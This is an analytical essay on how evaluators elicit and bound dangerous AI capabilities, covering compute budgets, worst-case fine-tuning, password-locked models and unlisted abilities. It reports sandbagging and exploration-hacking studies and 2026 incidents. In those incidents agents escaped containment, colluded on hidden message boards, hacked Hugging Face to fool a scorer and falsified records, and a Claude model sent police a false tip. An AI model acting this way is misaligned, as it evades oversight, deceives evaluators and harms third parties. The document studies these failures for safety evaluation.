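The simplest way to put in more effort is to try again. For a model with success rate p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds on 2 percent of attempts has a 64 percent chance of at least one success in 50 attempts and a 98 percent chance in 200. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) raised an open-weight model's score on a set of software problems from 15.9 percent with one attempt per problem to 56 percent with 250. Repetition helps an attacker most when they can tell which attempt worked, as they usually can with a break-in.

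Evaluators can also let a single attempt run longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six frontier models on five benchmarks with budgets well above the usual ones. When its working memory filled up, a model could replace earlier material with a summary and continue. It could also submit up to 999 answers in one run. The table shows how much the average score rose from the usual budget to the largest one tested.

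| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
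| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Scores on the software benchmarks rose little, partly because evaluators already run them with large budgets. HealthBench scores rose almost not at all with a budget about 600 times as large. AISI suspects that more compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and least where it gets little feedback.

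On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers added 25 points when the evaluators told it whether each answer was correct, but only 9 points when they did not. An attacker can get this feedback by trying an exploit on a copy of the target's software, so evaluators who withhold it are testing a weaker attacker than they should.

### Why a rising curve gives no upper bound

Evaluators can plot the share of runs that have succeeded by the time the model has used a given number of tokens. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score is only a lower bound, since a slightly larger budget would have given a higher one. Most curves for hacking tasks are still rising at that point. The models AISI tested solved about 8 percent of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if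 it gains less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the tested range. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, none of the ten models had a flat curve at 50 million tokens.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, the model would reach 55 percent with 1.25 billion tokens, at perhaps $250 a run. The trend has to end somewhere, because no success rate can exceed 100 percent, but a test that stops at 50 million tokens can't show where.

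A null result creates a different problem, because its curve is flat at zero and looks like a plateau. The Last Ones, an AISI test, simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have seen no successes and might have concluded that a larger budget wouldn't help.

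Evaluators can guard against this in two ways. One is to record partial progress. The simulated attack has 32 steps, so evaluators can see whether a model gets further with more tokens even if it never finishes. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the performance of seven models on this attack, and on a shorter one against an industrial control system, rose steadily with the logarithm of the token budget, without a plateau. The other way is to estimate beforehand how large a budget the task is likely to need. Across AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people multiplied the tokens required by about five to ten. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person a week needs billions of tokens. If a model fails with a smaller budget than the task is likely to need, the failure is weak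 evidence that the model can't do it.

Even a real plateau applies only to one way of searching. On HealthBench, longer runs gained almost nothing, but when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts, the share of conversations with at least one answer above the median score rose from 50 to 78 percent. On FrontierMath, the same change added less than 3 points on average, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Evaluators who want an upper bound would have to show a plateau for each way an attacker might use the tokens.

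A budget that was large enough for last year's model may also be too small for this year's. On hacking tasks, AISI estimated that the best recent models' 80 percent time horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, and the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens. Developers who use the same test budget for every model will therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

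Irregular proposes relating the curve to an attacker's finances through the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high for small budgets, because almost every attempt fails, and rises again for large ones, because the extra tokens go to attempts that would fail anyway. The lowest point shows roughly what a success costs an efficient attacker. The measure does not help if the evaluators have seen no successes, and its value falls as computing gets cheaper.

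### OpenAI's worst-case study of an open-weight model

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone could then train the model further, so the company needed to know how dangerous others could make it. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues searched for this worst case on OpenAI's behalf (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and several million dollars' worth of computing. This attacker could train the model a good deal further but could not build one like it from scratch. The researchers gave themselves an advantage by using OpenAI's best internal methods for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training rewards the successful attempts. They trained one version to be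 as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, with a command line and 264 practice hacking challenges. They made sure the tested versions would not refuse, so that a low score would reflect a lack of ability.

One comparison model was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. A score below o3's would therefore suggest that the new model was also below High. The other comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, whose weights anyone could already download. If those models scored about as well as the new model, releasing it would add little to what attackers already had.

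In biology, the specially trained model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and below it on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues did not train the rival models further, so they probably overestimated how much the release would add.

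The cybersecurity training helped little. The model scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed any simulated network attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up on promising approaches, which the training did not fix. Three further methods each added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues also extrapolated the pass@k curve for professional-level challenges and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of them. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for someone searching public source code for flaws but would probably deter someone who had to stay unnoticed on a live system.

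OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group found that the model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after robust further training with OpenAI's own methods. OpenAI also judged it unlikely that the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. These conclusions are based on the specific search OpenAI described, which cannot show that no amount of further training would make the model dangerous. Wallace and colleagues list several ways their search may have fallen short. Their training data were limited and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were basic, and they did not try adding back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

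Outsiders could check only part of this. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its urgent recommendations. However, OpenAI never published the thresholds for High capability, so readers cannot tell how close the model came to them. The study also left out better-resourced actors. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for its own purposes and publish the result, which an attacker could then use without paying for the retraining.

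OpenAI later applied the same result to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models it made by training the gpt-oss models further. Its reason was that the new models had received no additional biological or cybersecurity data. This seems fair as to the training, since the original search already allowed for much more dangerous training. But it also extends a finding about the methods of August 2025 to a later date.

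### Planting an ability to see whether evaluators find it

A large budget shows that evaluators worked hard, but not that they would have found the ability if the model had it. They can test their search by planting an ability in a model and trying to find it, as Kaur proposes. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models for this purpose in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a model to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the result with the model's score with the password.

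For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, further training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues had no good examples but could tell right answers from wrong ones, reinforcement learning still often worked. It did badly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that its answers were almost never right, so there was little to reward.

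If evaluators repeat this with many planted abilities, they can estimate their detection rate, d. They should also search models that lack the ability, to find the rate of false alarms, f. If π is the probability, before the search, that a new model has the ability, then after a null result it is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose evaluators find 18 of 20 planted abilities, raise no false alarms, and start with a 20 percent probability that the new model has the ability. With a detection rate d of 0.9, a null result reduces this probability to 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4 percent. But because the sample is small, the lower 95 percent confidence bound on the detection rate is only 71.7 percent, which gives a probability of about 6.6 percent. A developer who makes a safety claim should use this more cautious estimate.

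The next table repeats the cautious calculation for other results, with the same 20 percent starting point.

| Planted abilities found | Lower 95% bound on detection rate | Probability after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% | 10.1% |
| 18 of 20 | 72% | 6.6% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 3.4% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% | 1.2% |

These figures are valid only if the planted abilities are independent, so twenty models that hide an ability in the same way would provide little more evidence than one.

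False alarms affect a null result much less than a positive one. If evaluators wrongly reported the ability in a quarter of the models that lacked it, the probability that the ability was present after a null result would rise from 2.4 to 3.2 percent. After a positive result, the probability would be only 47 percent. Evaluations therefore need to distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, as Kaur pointed out.

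For misuse, developers can also include the chance that an attacker finds the ability, because a hidden ability leads to harm only if an attacker finds what the evaluators missed. If the probability that the model has the ability is 6.6 percent, and an attacker would have a 10 percent chance of finding it after the evaluators failed, the chance of both is about 0.7 percent. This is the strongest form of the argument from search, but the 10 percent depends on how similar the two searches are. An attacker who tries the same things with fewer resources will rarely find anything new, while one with a different method might find the ability easily.

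### Do planted abilities resemble natural ones?

A detection rate is useful only if natural abilities are about as hard to find as planted ones. Greenblatt and colleagues give reasons to think natural abilities may be harder to find. A password-locked model can follow one simple rule, while a natural ability might appear only in a complicated combination of circumstances. Their models had also practised the hidden task thoroughly, which may make the ability easier to find. In a small experiment with a toy task, models trained with the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had it added later. If the evaluators in the worked example would find only 45 percent of natural abilities, half their success rate with planted ones, the null result would leave a probability of about 12 percent that the model has the ability.

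Some planted abilities may instead be harder to find than natural ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team deliberately hid abilities from another team that was looking for them. Nobody hides a natural ability, except possibly the model itself. Evaluators could use both easy and hard cases and report a rate for each.

Evaluators could also calculate how often past searches failed if someone collected enough cases of natural abilities that earlier evaluators had missed, such as the hacking skill that Project Naptime brought out in GPT-4 Turbo. Greenblatt and colleagues turned to planted abilities partly because so few natural cases were known.

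Planting cannot calibrate a search for abilities that the model does not yet have. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes a model's accessible behaviour more reliable from training that extends what the model can reach. Greenblatt and colleagues say their method tests only for abilities that prompting could bring out, not for those that tools or extensive training might add. This limit matters little when users can reach a model only through a chat window. When the weights are open, attackers can create abilities as well as find them, so evaluators who detected most planted abilities would still have tested for only part of the danger.

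### Do attackers have better methods?

An attacker who can only reach the model online lacks advantages that evaluators usually have, such as being able to train the model further and use the developer's own tools. The developer may also notice and block thousands of suspicious attempts. Evaluators' training methods can be much better than attackers' too, since few attackers could match the reinforcement learning in OpenAI's study.

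But evaluators do not always use what they have. AISI and Irregular found that in hacking tests, recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as typical ones. A run costs about $10, so an attacker can easily outspend an evaluator who keeps to the usual limits. One developer promises in its safety framework to test models with the tools and scaffolding that a threat actor might use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes the promise, gave the framework only 25 percent for how it accounts for improvements made after training, and recommended more detail.

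A comparison with one expected attacker can also mislead, because an evaluator has one team and a popular model may have thousands of people looking for ways to misuse it. Suppose each of them has one chance in 1,000 of finding something that the evaluators missed. If 3,000 of them search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95 percent. That person may then publish the method, and others can use it without searching. Evaluators therefore have to compare their budget with the combined effort of everyone whose methods might spread, which is much harder to estimate than a single criminal's budget.

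Developers can reply that these searchers mostly repeat one another's ideas, so their combined effort is worth much less than their total hours suggest. They can also pay outsiders to attack a model before its release, which adds some of the same variety. It remains unclear how much variety is enough, so a developer who relies on this assumption should at least state how many different teams searched and how their methods differed.

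### Improvements found after release

Evaluators stop searching before release, while everyone else keeps searching and may find better scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The stronger models could practise on 5 percent of the questions from four sets of puzzles about what people believe and want. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.49 to 0.91.

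Most of this large gain came from moving unreliable reasoning out of the model and into ordinary code, sending each type of question to a suitable procedure, and enforcing the answer format. In one of the four sets, the answers followed rules that code could apply almost by itself. Many dangerous tasks are less regular than these puzzles, and nobody has a labelled set of practice questions for most of them. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a model's score at release is close to its limit. Weaker models gained more than stronger ones, so the risk is not confined to frontier models. A well-guarded model could also help someone write a scaffold for an older model that has no safeguards.

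Developers' rules for retesting are poorly suited to catching improvements in scaffolds. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) observes that developers already test with strong scaffolds but retest mostly after training events, such as a finished run or a jump in effective compute. A scaffold can improve between tests without any such event. The paper considers the risk greatest when a scaffold rewrites its own tools or how it divides up tasks, because a program that only repeats attempts has a built-in limit. It recommends that developers monitor whether a scaffold is extending itself as well as whether the weights have changed.

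Falling prices have a similar effect, even without new methods. If the price of computing falls by 90%, an attacker with $1,000 can make as many attempts as one with $10,000 could before.

A developer that controls access to its model can handle much of this by putting an end date on its claim, leaving a safety margin and repeating the search whenever a better scaffold appears. With open weights, the developer can repeat the search but cannot act on the result, so the original margin has to cover all later improvements. One way to estimate that margin is to run the newest methods on older models and measure how far the results exceed those at release.

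### What if the model holds back?

The argument from search also depends on the model not sandbagging, as do most other arguments from test results. Taylor and colleagues tested whether evaluators could recognise a sandbagging model. One team prepared five models, two of which imitated a weaker model on some or all tests unless they received a password. Another team had to identify those two.

After 160 hours without permission to train the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and was confident that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was fit for release. With another 80 hours and permission to train, the team caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but it also withdrew its correct suspicion of the other sandbagger, so it finished with two out of five correct. The team had run out of time to train that sandbagger on an example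 of the hacking task it was sandbagging on, and a later analysis indicated that doing so would probably have exposed it.

In that analysis, training on a single correct example of a task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. Removal matters more for a safety claim, because the developer needs to know what the model can do, not whether it was hiding that ability. But the final game had only two sandbagging models, and two successes out of two put the 95 percent lower bound on the detection rate at 22 percent. Taylor and colleagues say that they cannot estimate a rate.

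Reinforcement learning is less dependable against a model that resists it, because training has nothing to reinforce if the model never tries the successful approach. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to deliberately avoid good answers in biology and AI research tasks, then applied reinforcement learning in a setting modelled on OpenAI's worst-case study. The models kept their abilities hidden while performing normally on related tasks. Reinforcement learning had mostly worked in the 2024 experiments, but those models only imitated a weaker model and did not follow a strategy for underperforming.

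Here too, training on examples quickly recovered the abilities, and programs that monitored reasoning or actions could detect that the models were holding back. Jang and colleagues also found that current frontier models sometimes reason about suppressing their exploration if they have enough information about their training. The models seemed able to plan this but less inclined to do it.

In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning, the method that these models resisted. In cybersecurity, however, they also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger model, and its scores did not improve. The experiments with planted abilities suggest that this training would probably have revealed a hidden ability if the solutions demonstrated it. This is modest but useful evidence that the model's failures in cybersecurity were real.

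Evaluators need training examples of the right kind. Taylor and colleagues and Greenblatt and colleagues both found that when a model was holding back on some tasks, training it on other tasks did little to restore its performance on those. Training on safe tasks may therefore fail to bring out a dangerous ability that the model conceals, and good examples of the dangerous task may be hard to obtain or unsafe to write. If the ability exceeds that of any human expert, nobody could write the examples, and evaluators would have to use reinforcement learning or examples from another model that they trust.

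## Do abilities turn up that nobody had listed?

Evaluators can search only for abilities that somebody has thought of. This is also a problem for a developer who tests the known routes to serious harm, because a safety argument based on those tests fails if the model can cause the harm through an unlisted ability. Past surprises are some evidence of whether this happens, but they have to be sorted, because a model can also surprise its developers with abilities that were already listed.

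### Three kinds of surprise

An ability may be missing from every list, or it may be listed but turn out stronger than anyone expected. People may also know about an ability but not foresee where a model would use it.

An ability missing from the list is direct evidence against the threat modelling, because nobody has written a test or set a safety margin for it. When a listed ability is stronger than expected, the measurement was at fault, and better elicitation or a wider margin could have caught the problem. An unforeseen setting is harder to classify. The list of abilities may be complete, but a threat model also specifies an actor and a target, and the developer got those wrong.

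Whether an ability counts as unlisted depends on how finely the list divides abilities. "Hacking" covers nearly everything that AI agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026, but no list included "passing messages through the folder names of a software repository". A workable rule is to count an ability as missing from a list if a model could fail every test on the list and still have the ability.

GPT-3's ability to program is a fairly clear example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced the model in 2020, tested it on translation, arithmetic and news writing, among other things, but not on programming. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's researchers then noticed that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs from a description, although they had not specifically trained it to. A threat model based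 on the 2020 tests would have covered spam and disinformation but not software exploits. The programs were rudimentary, though, and evaluators had years to add hacking to their lists before models became good at it. They would not have that time if an ability were already dangerous when it first appeared.

Nobody can tell from the published record how often unlisted abilities turn up, because developers report what they notice, and an ability goes onto the lists as soon as somebody describes it.

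### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. In July 2026, OpenAI ran it on large numbers of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, there are 198 tasks that no model has solved, and some of them may be impossible. Many agents given these unsolved tasks looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

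METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside Artifactory. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Hacking was a listed ability, and the test was measuring it. It was evidently stronger than OpenAI had allowed for, since the agents found several previously unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company calling the incident "unprecedented". The threat model was not missing an ability in this case. But OpenAI had to make its claim about containment before it had the test result, and the harm happened during the test.

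The setting was also unusual because the models acted on their own inside the developer's research environment, whereas most threat models for cyberattacks involve a person misusing a released model. Yet Balesni and colleagues had described something close to this twenty months earlier. Their threat scenarios for scheming include a model that disables its own containment, and they warn that unacceptable outcomes can occur before a model's release. They also list models that deceive their evaluators, but those models underperform to look safe, while the July agents were trying to get credit for tasks they could not do.

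The agents' cooperation is the strongest candidate for a missing ability. OpenAI describes the coordination as unexpected. METR found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. An agent could therefore fail every single-agent test even though a thousand such agents would succeed together. However, OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks the improvised cooperation grew out of that training, which would make it a known ability used in a new setting. That description fits the individual skill, but single-agent tests could not measure what the group could do.

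Much of the surprise was about what the agents were inclined to do. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she had got wrong, including the scale of the cooperation, the agents' willingness to sacrifice their own results and their efforts to falsify records of their actions. The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how to fool the automated scorer. She had assumed they wanted to steal answers, but they had already worked out how to generate the answer to any ExploitGym task. Evaluators could have a complete list of abilities and still not foresee these motives. OpenAI also found that the models' inclination to compromise infrastructure depended on the set-up, and could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions.

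Developers who rely on threat models promise to revise them as evidence comes in, but they can do so only if what one team sees reaches the people who maintain the threat models. In this case, evidence appeared two months before the attack, when an agent left a note for other agents during a training run on 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, and staff advised that the test could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not recognized the significance of the messages.

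Agents also used channels outside OpenAI's systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the company confirmed in September that its agents had turned a little-known German wiki into another message board.

### Ordinary abilities on real websites

Anthropic's disclosures that autumn involved much simpler abilities. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four categories of behaviour. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

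In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It landed on a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the police a tip falsely claiming to have seen someone who matched the suspect's description. The police system marked the tip as spam. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that models also filed visa forms during tests.

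No list of dangerous abilities includes filling in a web form, nor should we expect one to. Inability arguments rule out a route to harm by finding a necessary step that the model cannot perform, so they don't work when every step is this ordinary. These incidents were too minor to refute a method that covers only serious harm, but a serious harm could also consist of ordinary steps, for example if thousands of agents flooded an emergency service with plausible reports.

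Haiku's instructions had a similar gap, because whoever wrote them had listed the harmful actions they could think of. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

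Some of the other incidents of 2026 involved more dangerous skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which UK AISI deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Here too, evaluators knew the model could hack but had not foreseen how it would use that skill in that environment.

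Developers can search their records for more cases, but they have to know what to look for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four break-ins that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. This is good evidence that few similar incidents remain hidden, but the search would have missed any harm that left no trace of internet access.

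The table sorts these cases.

| Case | Kind of surprise | Does it count against threat modelling? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 writes programs | Missing ability | Yes, though the ability was weak at first |
| GPT-4 Turbo exploits software flaws with Project Naptime's scaffold | Stronger than expected | No; evaluators had a relevant test and elicited too little |
| July agents break out and hack Hugging Face | Stronger than expected, in an unforeseen setting | Partly; others had already published a similar scenario |
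| July agents work together | Disputed: missing ability or unforeseen setting | Yes, where evaluators test one agent at a time |
| Claude submits forms on real websites | Unforeseen setting | Yes in principle, though the harm was minor |

None of the 2026 incidents is an undisputed case of an ability that nobody had listed. They are stronger evidence against developers' assumptions about who acts, where and in what numbers. This is only partly reassuring, because a described route to harm that assumes the wrong actor or setting can mislead evaluators as badly as one that omits an ability.

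### How the lists of tracked harms have changed

If companies keep adding harms to their official lists, the earlier lists were presumably incomplete. Three leading developers have all revised theirs since 2023.

| Developer | Early list | Later list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: catastrophic misuse; autonomous replication | August 2026: misalignment in high-stakes settings; automated research and development; chemical and biological weapons |
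| OpenAI | December 2023: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | April 2025: biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine-learning research | September 2025: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |

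The changes to the companies' lists are weaker evidence of gaps than they seem. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had already listed nine dangerous abilities, including manipulation, deception, AI development and self-proliferation. Most of the abilities the companies added later were known concerns like these. Google DeepMind and OpenAI made opposite decisions about manipulation, but both knew of the risk.

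But a short list of broad headings is easy to keep complete. "Cybersecurity" stayed on OpenAI's list throughout, and the July attack fell under it. Evaluators need routes that are specific enough to test, and they can learn little from the headings about how many of those routes are missing. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI acknowledged the general problem and committed to a continuing search for "unknown unknowns".

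### Estimating the unseen remainder

Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed without knowing what it missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose a biologist catches *n* butterflies and sees *f*₁ species exactly once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is approximately

f₁ / n

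We can see why by removing one butterfly from the collection. Its species would be new to the rest only if the biologist had caught that species only once. If we repeat this for each of the n butterflies, we get a new species f₁ times.

An evaluator could do the same with 1,000 randomly chosen sessions of real use, recording the ability that each session relied on. If 12 abilities appeared exactly once, about 1.2 percent of further sessions would show an ability that was not in the sample. The standard error of this estimate is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n, where n is the number of sessions and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of abilities seen once and twice. If f₂ is 8, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.2 percent.

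Marcel Böhme applied the idea to software in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018). In fuzzing, testers feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. Böhme treats each input as a draw and each part of the program it reaches as a species. If 10 million random inputs have reached five branches of the code exactly once each, the next input has about one chance in 2 million of reaching a new branch. When testers also count every new bug as a species, that figure is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an unseen bug. They can then decide when further testing is no longer worthwhile.

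The simple rule requires the draws to come from a fixed distribution, but many fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) shows that the usual estimators then substantially understate the remaining risk. Red-teamers also follow up promising leads, so the estimators may understate the risk that remains after red-teaming too.

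For AI models, the estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator divides up abilities, which have no natural unit. With a finer division, more abilities appear only once, so the same sessions give a higher estimate.

The rule estimates how often something new would appear, not how many new things there are. A remainder of 1.2 percent could be one fairly common ability or a million rare ones. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates that there are at least about f₁² / 2f₂ unseen kinds, which is nine here. A safety claim would need an upper limit, which the formula does not give.

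The rule also does not measure severity, because it uses only counts. The unseen 1.2 percent might be entirely unusual verse forms, or it might include a way to disable a power grid. An ability that appears once in 100 million sessions adds only 0.000001 percentage points to the unseen share, however much damage it could do.

Like the zero-success bound, the estimate applies only to the distribution that the evaluator sampled. Chat sessions don't show what the same model would do with a new scaffold, for an attacker, or among a thousand other agents. A sample of runs by isolated agents could have produced a very low estimate even just before the agents found one another.

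### Letting a model search for abilities

Rather than wait for new abilities to appear in use, evaluators can look for them. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The procedure repeats five steps:

1. The scientist sees a random selection from an archive of earlier tasks, which starts with a few trivial ones.
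2. It proposes a new type of task, as a program that contains examples, instructions and a method of scoring.
3. It checks the program for errors and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject.
4. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
5. The subject attempts the task several times. If it consistently succeeds, the archive records an ability, and if it consistently fails, a weakness.

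With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, from puzzles and programming to legal interpretation, at about 10 cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out a sequence of three arithmetic operations. Survey respondents judged 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid and mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, although it was slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks.

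After 5,000 rounds, about 20 percent of the proposals were still new, compared with an average of 27 percent over the whole run. Lu and colleagues conclude that the search had not fully uncovered GPT-4o's abilities. The 20 percent is not a Good-Turing estimate, because the scientist model searched for original tasks instead of drawing them at random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as the scientist for the same subject, found 2,873 new tasks, more than twice as many as the first scientist. The rate of discovery depends heavily on how varied the scientist model's ideas are, so Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientists.

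The method finds tasks that no benchmark designer had written, but these experiments covered only short text exchanges. The scientist had instructions not to use the internet or the file system, so the search could not have revealed what the July agents did. The scoring is also weakest on very hard tasks, where a dangerous new ability would most likely be found. Lu and colleagues recommend using the method to supplement existing safety tests, not replace them.

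Later systems make the search more orderly or more realistic. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025), Afkanpour and colleagues use a language model to divide a field such as mathematics into hundreds of narrower abilities. They test some of these and predict the tested model's scores on the rest. This can fill gaps within a field, but somebody has to choose the field. Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, uses one model to probe another through long simulated conversations that include invented tools, and a third model to grade the transcripts. It looks for troubling behaviour rather than ability, which suits the surprises of 2026 better. However, people usually supply the opening scenarios.

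### What the EU Code asks for beyond its named risks

European rules also require developers to look beyond a fixed list. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Signatories must also list other risks that could arise from their model and be systemic, analyse the nature and sources of each, and decide which ones apply.

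The Code requires developers to take account of monitoring after release, serious incidents and near misses, including information about similar models, and anything relevant that the EU's AI Office or its scientific panel communicates. It also suggests using literature reviews, incident databases and forecasts, and calls for open-ended testing to identify unexpected behaviour.

Under these rules, an accident at one company should lead its competitors to add risks to their own lists. After July 2026, for example, a signatory would struggle to justify a threat model in which agents never cooperate without permission. The Code gives companies no way to tell when they have searched enough for further risks, so two companies could both comply and produce very different lists.

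The Code's timing is another weakness. It asks for lighter tests throughout a model's life, but the full process of identifying and assessing risks must be done at least before the model goes on the market. That deadline may never apply to a model like the one that did most of the damage in July, which OpenAI never intended to release.

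## Does a low general score rule out a specific dangerous ability?

Developers know a model's pretraining loss before anyone uses the model, so a limit on loss would have applied in time even to the unreleased model behind most of July's damage. It would also cover abilities that nobody has listed, provided that high loss rules them out. For that to hold, a model with high loss must be weak in general, and a model that is weak in general must lack the specific ability that a harm requires.

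### Equal loss, unequal ability

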